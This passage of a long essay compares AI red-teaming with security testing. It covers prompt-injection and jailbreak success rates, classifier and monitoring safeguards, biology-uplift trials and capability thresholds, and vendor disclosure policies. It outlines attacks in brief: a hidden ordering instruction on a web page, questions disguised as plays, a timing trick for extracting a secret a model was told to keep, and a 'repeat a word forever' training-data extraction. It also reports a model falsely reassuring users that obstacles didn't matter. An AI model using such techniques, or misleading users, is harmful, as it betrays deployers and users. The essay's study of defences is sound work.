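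The computing overhead of a filter can fall quickly. According to a table that OwnYourAI reproduces from Anthropic's research, a later version had 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers found serious flaws in it at roughly a quarter of the previous generation's rate. In 1,700 hours they did not find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every forbidden question in the test.

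Researchers have repeatedly defeated published safeguards, including some that had performed well against known attacks. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the subject closely, advised against using a model anywhere that an injection could do irreversible damage, even after 6,000 attempts to inject instructions into one system had failed. The rule of three would put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%, but that limit does not apply to a cleverer attacker.

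### Limits on what a model can do

David C would rather spend the effort on ordinary software that restricts the model's actions, because it can enforce a rule every time. One proposal is to temporarily limit a model that reads someone's text to the powers that person has. When the supplier's assistant opens an unknown manufacturer's web page, it would no longer be able to place orders. The hidden sentence "order fifty of these" might still mislead the model, but no order would go through.

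Tests of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, suggest that the actions available to a model affect how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen and mouse, an attacker with 200 attempts had a 57.1% chance of success, even with safeguards on. The two settings also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of restrictions alone.

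Anthropic's browser test comes closer to doing so. Its strongest protection combines probes, which flag suspicious material before the model acts on it, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Testers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and the July report gives these results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, both safeguards |
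|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0 |

With both safeguards on, even the weaker models did almost as well as the best one. The Decoder called the Opus 5 result a big deal because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's older safeguards had only reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, while a new set reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic said then that even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk".

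Attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios, but that result is still consistent with them breaking up to about 2% of similar ones. According to the September report, the attacks in its browser test came from work on an older model, Opus 4.7, so somebody who studied the current model and its safeguards might do better. Real attackers, however, usually can't practise on the system they are targeting, and each failed attempt gives the system's owner a chance to notice them.

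Monitoring is meant to catch attacks while they are still being refined. David C recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs and every action it takes, because an attacker who is refining an attack will probably cause some failed actions first. Monitoring doesn't make the model more resistant to attack, and it helps only if somebody reads the alerts in time. The company must also pay to store the logs and protect the private conversations in them.

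Safeguards can interfere with one another too. Anthropic's filters for cyberattacks and biological weapons sometimes redirect requests to the older Opus 4.8. On the Gray Swan benchmark, this happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs and about half of its coding runs, so customers often got a weaker model than they had chosen. In a separate coding test, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, when Anthropic began including these redirected requests. Sonnet 5's rate barely changed. Opus 4.8 had been much easier to attack in July, so the redirects may explain the rise, although they made no noticeable difference for Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

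None of the limits on actions would help much with the scene about growing a virus, because the harm is in the text itself and the assistant can't be useful without producing text. Developers have to rely mainly on training, filters and monitoring to deal with failures like that.

### Security's own unpatchable flaws

Security people can reply that they have lived with permanent flaws for years. Sinha and colleagues give two examples, Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. A wrong prediction leaves traces that another program can use to infer secrets. Manufacturers can't remove the whole class without giving up much of the speed. Networks use BGP to announce which internet addresses they can reach, but it was not built to check that these announcements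 are true. Too much of the internet depends on BGP for anyone to replace it.

The security industry handles flaws it can't remove much as AI developers do. It patches particular exploits where it can, makes attacks harder and adds several layers of defence around the weak part. AI red-teamers should learn from that experience.

Spectre and BGP are exceptions, though. Most software vulnerabilities have a feasible fix, often a small change to the code, and security's deadlines, identifiers and scanning tools are all designed on the assumption that one exists. Few model failures can be closed for good, so an AI team would have mostly permanent flaws to watch, whereas a security team might have only a handful alongside thousands that it can fix.

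The digital signature scheme HAWK had a flaw that could be repaired, but the repair was not worthwhile. A digital signature scheme is a mathematical method for proving who sent a message, and HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack in about 60 hours. The attack exploits a symmetry in the lattice, the grid-like structure on which HAWK depends.

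Van Gent and Pulles (2025) recount that other researchers had already broken the mathematical assumption behind HAWK, and that its designers amended the assumption to allow for the discovery. Van Gent and Pulles also showed that any further symmetry of the right kind would halve the scheme's security, measured in bits, and Mythos Preview found such a symmetry.

Anthropic's attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a practice target, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The program could recover a key in under four hours on a large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The full-sized versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but made HAWK uncompetitive with other candidates. The designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

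The HAWK case resembles a model failure more closely than PHP2Shell does, because no programmer had made a mistake and no patch to the code would have helped. But HAWK's designers knew exactly which symmetry had caused the weakness, how much security was lost and what restoring it would require. A developer who retrains a model doesn't learn exactly what was wrong or how much protection the training added. HAWK was also easy to withdraw because nobody had deployed it.

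With BGP, people discovered how much a flaw mattered only after they had come to depend on the protocol. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues thought companies could still avoid this with AI, because they weren't yet committed to insecure designs. David C is more worried. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of break-ins to change programmers' habits. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt later.

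### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Finding and fixing a vulnerability makes software safer only if it reduces an attacker's chance of finding another. Removing five flaws helps a great deal if a program has ten, but hardly hinders attackers if it has ten thousand. Security researchers argued about this in the 2000s, and two studies reached different results.

Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) examined how often people reported vulnerabilities in several operating systems. If finding and patching vulnerabilities were depleting them, reports should have become rarer as a product aged. Rescorla could not rule out a constant reporting rate, and so saw little evidence that the searching and patching had improved the software.

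In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied 140 vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system over 15 releases and seven and a half years. They found that 62% were in the original code rather than added later, and that people reported these original flaws less often as time went on. They estimated that about two-thirds of the original flaws had been found by the end of the study. The first half of those reported took more than two and a half years to appear, even though OpenBSD's developers cared unusually strongly about security.

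OpenBSD improved partly because 61% of the code in its last studied release was unchanged from the first, so flaws removed from that code stayed removed. A new language model may have an entirely different set of parameters. The developer can still use its collection of past attacks to train and test the new model, but the results for Mythos 5 suggest that even if this collection grows for years, there is no guarantee that each new model will learn the same lessons from it.

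The evidence on whether model failures can be patched is mixed. Known attacks do stop working over time. Anthropic retired an older prompt injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI says that the commonly used tests are no longer hard enough for its latest models. But high scores may mean only that developers have dealt with the attacks in those tests.

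Gray Swan's benchmark gives some idea of what happens when the list of attacks grows. Gray Swan runs regular competitions in which people invent new attacks, and between July and September it added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set that Anthropic reports. With 15 attempts, an attacker's success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0% on the old set and 4.8% on the enlarged one. Part of the increase may come from the handovers to Opus 4.8, which the September test included for the first time, but the contestants evidently had no trouble finding new attacks. The success rate against Fable 5.1, the newer model, was 1.0% on the enlarged set, so developers were also making progress.

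It is more encouraging that red-teamers found serious flaws in Anthropic's classifiers at a falling rate. The decline shows that a better system can make flaws harder to find, but it doesn't establish depletion, because each rate comes from a different version of the system. Depletion would mean that flaws became harder to find in the same version as developers repaired only the ones that testers reported.

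### Evidence that would settle the question

An experiment modelled on the OpenBSD study could directly measure whether repairs deplete a model's supply of failures. A developer would keep one model available for a year or more and repair it only in response to reported failures. Every three months, a new team with the same skills, budget and time would attack it. If successive teams needed more and more hours to find their first serious failure, the supply would be shrinking. Each team would also attack an unrepaired copy of the model, to show how much of any change came from differences between the teams.

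Developers could also test whether retraining fixes the cause of a failure or only a symptom. For example, they could train a model on failures that involve plays and memoirs, then test it on forms left out of training, such as letters and interviews. If the model improved equally on all of them, it would have learned something general about the request. If it improved only on plays and memoirs, the retraining would be more like a patch for two exploits.

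A model that keeps instructions and data separate by construction, with an argument that no input can cross the boundary, would show that prompt injection can be patched. The model would also have to remain useful, since an assistant that never acts on anything it reads can't process a purchase order. Prompt injection would then be an ordinary vulnerability, with a known fix that some companies had applied and others hadn't. The fix wouldn't prevent jailbreaks or mistakes that happen without an attacker.

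### Work that stays open

A penetration tester who finds SQL injection on the supplier's website can recommend a parameterised query, check that the programmers have used one and mark the issue as fixed. If the tester finds prompt injection in the ordering assistant, they have to help the supplier decide how much of the risk to accept.

The report would therefore cover the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards. This includes how often the attack still succeeds and the worst it could achieve with the assistant's present powers. An assistant that follows hidden instructions once in a thousand attempts may be acceptable if all it can do is put gloves in a basket, but the same rate would be alarming if the assistant could change where the company sends its payments. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a suitable place for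 a language model. A tester has to be willing to write that in the report.

A named person at the supplier would then have to accept the risk and set a date to review it. The tester would keep the successful attacks and rerun them whenever the developer changed the model or the supplier let the assistant do something new. Rerunning only old attacks would make the assistant look safer than it is, so the tester would also need time on each visit to invent new ones. The tester could start from the attacks people had tried since the last visit, which the monitoring logs would record.

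## Whether testers need expertise in biology, chemistry and other fields

A security tester can use the ordering assistant's permissions and spending limit to work out the worst that a prompt injection could do at the laboratory supplier. The scene in which a retired technician describes growing a virus is harder to assess, because judging the possible harm requires knowledge of virology.

### What it takes to judge a biology answer

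Someone who knew very little about memory management could have seen that Calif's attack on PHP succeeded, because the server ran a program it should have refused. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, describes security vulnerabilities as usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to rate for severity. It adds that harmful outputs often lack these qualities.

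A biology answer also has no immediate effect that a tester can observe, so someone has to judge whether the method is correct, whether it is new and whether an attacker could use it. A correct method may already be in textbooks, and a new one may be wrong even if the model describes it fluently. A method that is both correct and new may still be useless to an attacker without the equipment or years of practice. A security tester can look up parts of the answer online, but then has to judge whether the search results are right.

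Usefulness also depends on who is asking. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a task, compared with working without it. An answer that saves a student months of reading may tell a virologist nothing new, and the student may not understand a hint that would help the virologist. An expert who grades the technician's speech can say with some confidence whether it is accurate, but without an experiment with novices, the expert can only estimate how much it would help them.

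### Designing tests, eliciting answers and judging harm

Red-teamers have to design the test, elicit the behaviour and judge the harm, and they need a biologist more for some of these tasks than others.

A red team needs a subject expert from the start, when it designs the test. The team has to decide which attacker it is worried about and which steps that attacker would find hard. A tester without that expertise could spend a week tricking a model into revealing something that undergraduates learn in their first term. A virologist would choose questions whose answers are hard to find, and would know what a dangerous answer might contain.

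Getting a model to answer is mostly a job for people who know models well. Hiding a question in a play, or spreading it over twenty messages, takes little knowledge of biology. When developers want to know what a model is capable of, they can test a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, which makes such disguises unnecessary. In the human-run biology tests for its September 2026 report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generally gave participants a version like this so that they could ask their questions directly. Even so, science fellows at the company, who joined the red-teaming for the first time, found that they had to draw on their own expertise to phrase questions that brought out useful information.

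Testers need subject expertise to judge harm when the harm depends on whether the model's answer is correct. A team that only measures refusals does not need a biologist, because anyone can tell whether a model refused a forbidden question. But its count would include dangerous and useless answers alike.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft use experts

OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a campaign works. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results, and the outside testers then narrow or widen the list. Ideally, each area has a starting hypothesis about what the risk is, who would cause it and who would be harmed. In the natural sciences, testers check whether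 the model changes the speed, accuracy or cost of dangerous work, or the expertise it requires.

Testers may get an early version with no safeguards, the finished product or something in between. They record their prompts, the model's answers, a risk rating and the reasons for it. For OpenAI's o1 models, scientists assessed how well the models could write protocols for biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety. Other releases needed different testers; for DALL-E 3, for example, OpenAI gave more weight to misinformation and to bias in pictures.

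Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more expertise as models reason better about difficult subjects, because people will have to know more to judge how risky an answer is. They also admit that this kind of testing is slow and expensive, so OpenAI turns the experts' prompts into automated tests that it can rerun cheaply on later models. Readers also have less reason to suspect outside testers of protecting the company. Ahmad and colleagues say that government AI safety institutes include red-teaming in their evaluations too.

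Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. It uses language models to grade many of the answers, and finds that they do well at simple tasks such as spotting hate speech or sexual content. They are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several operations, the team asked specialists to assess material that neither its own members nor a model could evaluate. Security testers are themselves specialists in one of these fields, and are as well placed to judge whether a model's attack code works as a chemist is to judge a synthesis.

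Experts can put some of their judgement into written guidance for other people to apply. Microsoft has been working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to users in distress. The guidelines set out scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and describe the harm each kind of reply could do. Experts can also save work by identifying tests that aren't needed. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that a small model with a rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need testing on that subject.

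### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on uplift in a biology laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous biology questions.

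The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Researchers commonly use this virus in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received safety training, a list of goals, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. Coordinators collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together, so the staff who assessed it could not tell which group it came from.

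The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. People with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but chance could plausibly explain that gap too. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

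The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and these novices, but it was too small to distinguish a modest effect from none. Only nine people finished the central tasks, and two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the ranking. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

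The result is also limited because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the work. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, and users have become more practised. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

In the trial, models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts didn't foresee all of the trial's results. In a separate survey, subject specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. So even a qualified virologist who reads a model's answer and predicts that it would help a novice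 could be badly wrong.

No security tester could have run this trial alone. It needed a laboratory with suitable safety controls, biologists to define success at each task, an ethics board's approval, a statistician to assign the groups and more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. A security tester could have helped block the control group's access to AI tools and check the records for cheating.

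### Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons

Companies have to decide how to release a model long before anyone could finish a trial like that. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds that compare the model with human expertise. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

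Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1, although it says it can't be fully confident that they have. This precaution saves some expert labour, because once the matching safeguards are in place, the company has less need to prove that a model reached the threshold. Deciding whether a model has reached CB-2 is harder. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

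For Mythos 5.1 in September, the company asked experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model. They rated its uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Each expert rated scenarios they had developed with the model, so they weren't judging identical work, and three chemists are too few to show whether the 0 was unusual.

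Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, citing weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Until challenged, the model tended to reassure users that practical obstacles didn't matter. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their plans. Expert judges are useful in practice because a tester who can't see the mistakes would probably overrate the danger.

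Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2.

In November the company again decided against CB-2, this time for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model for up to 16 hours on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

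Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major model releases, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His complaint about scores is fair. A single score may not show whether a model can replace a world-leading expert, but unless the company states beforehand what evidence would count, outsiders can't check its decision even if they see every score.

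### Findings that nobody can publish

Early security hackers proved their skill by publishing attacks that anyone could try. A red-teamer who gets a model to give sound advice on making a weapon can't publish the advice, and often can't publish the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a jailbreak before it is widely known can speed up misuse. Grades are sensitive too. If an expert marks twenty of a model's answers and finds two correct, an attacker who saw the marks would know which two to trust.

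Publication therefore tends to involve committee review or redaction. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' work, then authorised publication. Anthropic redacted parts of its August 2026 assessment of its models' dangers, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of those redactions. Outsiders have to rely largely on the company's summary to judge how good the biology testers were.

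Secrecy makes it hard for biology red-teamers to build a reputation, because they can probably say the least about their best findings. A penetration tester looking for a job can point to a list of CVE identifiers, but a biology red-teamer may be able to say only which model they tested and for which company. A new employer would have to ask that company whether the work was any good.

Beginners also have trouble getting practice. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of them were harmless. It still barred dual-use work, meaning research that could help or harm, in fields such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A less restricted model is available through a verification programme, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos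 5.2* (2026) invites applications from organisations doing beneficial biomedical research, so a self-taught tester without an institution would have difficulty qualifying. They could download an open-weight model without needing approval, but practising alone on weapons questions would be reckless, and an investigator might find it hard to distinguish from a real attempt to develop a weapon.

Testers with scientific credentials still need vetting. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). A tester's questions may look exactly like an attacker's, so a developer has to know who is asking and why. Vetting takes time and favours people the developer or government already knows. Experts may also have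 interests of their own. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access to a model can give a scientist an unfair advantage in research or business.

Examiners could partly avoid the secrecy problem by testing candidates on harmless material. They could give candidates an AI model's answers about an ordinary laboratory procedure, some of them subtly wrong, and see who finds the errors. One of Anthropic's September exercises had a defensive goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Candidates could show their skill in public on tasks like these, but the tasks wouldn't show that they understand weapons or can keep a secret.

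### Whether security testers could borrow the experts

Security people can point out that they already work with specialists. When they test an insulin pump, they need a clinician to say what a changed dose would do to a patient, and at a chemical plant they need an engineer to say which valves are dangerous to open. They have also adapted to testing cars, and they could adapt to working with the chemists and virologists whom Sinha and colleagues would consult.

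Consulting an expert works well when the security tester can finish their part first. For example, the tester can prove that an intruder could set an infusion pump to any dose, and a clinician can then assess the harm. Similarly, the tester can show that an ordering assistant is open to prompt injection and will buy anything if instructions on a web page say to. But when the danger is in the text of an answer, the tester has no such result to give the expert. The expert has to help choose the questions before the test and grade the answers afterward, which is a larger role than a consultant usually has.

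Testers can find many AI failures without scientific training. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing product with an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems, which is ordinary security work. In another operation, the team gave an image generator prompts about bosses and secretaries, ran each one 50 times and labelled the apparent genders by hand. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, one participant compares the work to content moderation on the internet. But a tester who doesn't speak the user's language, or doesn't know which insults matter in a particular country, will miss failures that a local would notice.

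The need for experts may also shrink as models become better at grading. Microsoft's warning about specialised subjects dates from January 2025, and models have learned a lot of biology since. Anthropic ran several automated tests on Mythos 5.1, including virology questions with images and an RNA design task that compared its results with those of 57 skilled people. Experts had to write the questions or supply the human scores, but only once, and Anthropic can reuse the tests on each new model.

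Automated grading is weakest for the open-ended plans that mattered most to the CB-2 decision. Mythos 5.1 was overconfident about what its designs could do, and a grader with the same fault might approve a plan that would fail. Using a model to decide whether models have reached the level of a world-leading expert is also somewhat circular, because a model good enough to be trusted with that decision may already have reached that level.

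The crop exercise gives some support to the view that fewer specialists will be needed. Anthropic paired each of five biologists with an expert in using language models and gave them 16 hours. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' main advantage was noticing small technical problems, such as a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

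A general biologist with a good model could perhaps do much of the work that a red team would otherwise give to a virologist, but five teams working on one problem are weak evidence for this. The participants were also producing a plan, while a red-team judge has to find the flaws in someone else's, and the specialists were better at noticing flaws. Independent domain experts still did the grading.

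### Measuring how much expert labour is needed

Researchers could test whether red teams need specialists by using harmless questions about ordinary laboratory work in place of dangerous ones. They would collect several hundred model answers and establish which were correct by running the procedures or by having a large panel of specialists agree. Security testers, general biologists, specialists and automated graders would then judge the same answers, alone and in pairs. If a security tester working with a strong model made as few errors as a specialist, red teams could reserve specialists for disputed cases. If the pair confidently approved wrong answers or dismissed correct ones as nonsense, red teams would still need specialists for routine judgments.

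Several experts should also rate the same transcripts, because the spread among Anthropic's three chemists could have come from the scenarios, the raters or both. Companies could reduce disagreement between raters with larger panels and clearer marking guides, but if the scenarios caused most of the spread, companies would need to test more scenarios.

None of this would show how much a model helps an attacker. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the novice trial with current models and several times as many people, then check how well expert ratings of the models' answers had predicted the results. If the ratings predicted the results well, companies could rely on expert panels between trials, but poor predictions would mean that even the best-qualified experts had mostly been guessing how much the models help.

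### Mixed teams and short engagements

Red teams would probably keep a permanent core of people who know models, security and statistics, and bring in scientists for days at a time. Outside evaluation already tends to be brief. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, had access for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. It used five tasks to examine how far the model might speed up AI research. Although the subject wasn't biology, the timetable gives an idea of how long a visiting scientist might have.

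A virologist might spend two days at the laboratory supplier at the start, choosing the questions and writing a marking guide. The security tester could then run the attacks alone for a few weeks, until the virologist returned to grade a sample of the answers and any that the tester or the automated grader had trouble grading.

The tester would need to know enough biology to follow the marking guide, and to stop and call the virologist when an answer went beyond it. They would also have to handle dangerous text as carefully as a penetration tester handles stolen passwords, limiting access and recording who has read it. The main report could give the virologist's overall rating, and the answers could go in a separate file for a few named people at the supplier and the developer.

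## Who can repair a model, and whom testers depend on

The laboratory supplier and the developer of its model could both act on the tester's report, but in different ways. Abbott would call acting on the report "treatment", and in both security and AI, someone other than the tester usually does it. A tester's influence therefore depends on how many people can provide treatment and how many of them would pay to learn that it is needed.

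### Who can act on a software flaw

Several parties can usually reduce the danger from a flaw in ordinary software, even if few of them can remove it.

- The vendor can change the code, release a patch, warn its customers or withdraw the product.
- An open-source maintainer can do the same for a free program, but so can anyone else with the skill. PHP's code is public, so a company that still runs PHP 8.1, which has no official fix for PHP2Shell, could write its own or pay somebody to write one.
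- The organisation that uses the software can install the patch, mitigate the flaw while it waits for one, or eventually buy a different product.
- A hired consultant can't change the vendor's code, but can tell the client which of these steps to take first and check afterwards that they worked.

### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and only the developer can change its parameters. Some developers let customers train a variant of the model through an online service, but they decide what the service allows.

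The supplier can still filter what customers type and what the assistant answers, rewrite the assistant's instructions, remove its ability to place orders, or move to another developer's model. Each option has drawbacks. A filter that blocks every mention of growing viruses would annoy the supplier's customers, some of whom are virologists with legitimate orders. A new model would need testing from the beginning and might have the same weakness. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Switching might therefore help, but only if the supplier chose a less vulnerable model.

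The supplier's filter would also protect only the supplier's assistant. Someone who wanted instructions for growing a virus could still ask the developer's own chatbot, or any other product built on the model.

With an open-weight model, the supplier could retrain its own copy, or hire a specialist to do it, without the developer's help. But nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models have to defend against attackers who can inspect and alter everything, and that these developers can't mitigate a vulnerability after release. A would-be poisoner can also train the refusals out of a newer version.

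Someone who is free to repair a model may still be unable to do so. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* warns that a product may depend on a particular version of someone else's model, which makes updating difficult, and that companies often build in models whose workings they can't examine.

### Whether only the developer can fix it

Three failures at the supplier show how much the answer varies.

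| Failure | What the supplier can do | What the developer of a closed model can do |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sees another customer's orders | Add the missing check | Nothing |
| The assistant obeys an order hidden in a web page | Require a person to confirm purchases | Train the model to resist such instructions |
| The assistant describes how to grow a virus | Filter its own assistant | Retrain the model or filter its answers for every customer |

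Companies that build on other people's models do repair problems like the second one. Cursor makes a programming tool that can run on models such as Anthropic's Claude. An attacker could use prompt injection to make Cursor's agent run any program they chose, and Cursor patched its own product to prevent this. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025), which covered CISA's plan for sharing reports of attacks on AI, noted that any company running a model in its own applications could be hacked if it failed to patch new flaws.

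Sinha and colleagues likewise expect vulnerabilities in complex AI systems to come mostly from how models and software depend on each other, rather than from the model alone. NVIDIA goes a little further, arguing that most defects lie in applications. Both arguments are persuasive about harmful actions, which a deployer can restrict, but much less persuasive about dangerous text. Only the developer of a closed model can make that text harder for everyone to get, and nobody can do this for an open-weight model.

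### Who decides what counts as a flaw

A company has to agree that a failure exists before it repairs it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined which problems 264 AI companies were willing to accept reports of. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and left out businesses that had only added a chatbot to their website. They searched for each company's disclosure policy where a tester would look, including its website, the main bug bounty platforms and the standard file in which websites give a security contact. Two of them independently coded a sample of the passages about AI and agreed closely.

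Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no channel for reports, not even an email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 48% did, compared with 17% of the rest, so a tester who finds a failure in an application will usually have no rule to follow for reporting it. Piao and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because application companies don't control the models they use. They want these companies to either forward relevant reports or disclose whose model their product uses.

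Policies that mentioned AI were fairly consistent about familiar security problems and much less consistent about other failures. The table shows how often policies put some common types of failure in or out of scope.

| Type of failure | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
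| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Eight companies refused some reports because the reports showed too little impact on security, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that testers couldn't reproduce the failures consistently, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Google explained in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That makes sense if the worry is one customer attacking another, but it ignores the people a user might later poison with the model's help.

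These counts are small, and the data stop in August 2025 and leave out private programmes. A policy that doesn't mention AI also isn't a refusal to fix AI flaws. Cursor had such a policy and still patched its prompt injection flaw. Even with these limits, it is clear enough that companies readily accept reports about stolen data or stolen models and often decline reports about their models' outputs.

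Software vendors also write their own policies, as PHP's developers did, but a vendor would struggle to persuade anyone that strangers should be able to run programs on its customers' servers. By contrast, when a company calls its model's output expected behaviour, it has largely decided that there was no failure.

The cryptographer Matthew Green received two different responses to one discovery, as he describes in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic send part of their hidden reasoning to customers' software in encrypted form, so that the software can return it with the next request. Green couldn't decrypt the reasoning, but found that he could replay it in a different customer's account. He could also work out a secret that a model had been instructed to keep, by asking it to do a long calculation if one digit of the secret was 1 and a short one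 if it was 0, then measuring how long it took.

OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce his report, and his scripts reached the company too late to change its answer. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications, though it might warn programmers to take more care. Green thought that decision was fine. He took the two replies as permission to publish. Publishing helped him roughly as it had helped the hackers on Bugtraq, and by August other researchers had developed his idea into a working attack.

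### A flaw that two developers shared

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher working on something else, noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly when a prompt repeated the word "poem". Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) turned this into an attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. They asked the model to repeat the word forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then produced unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data.

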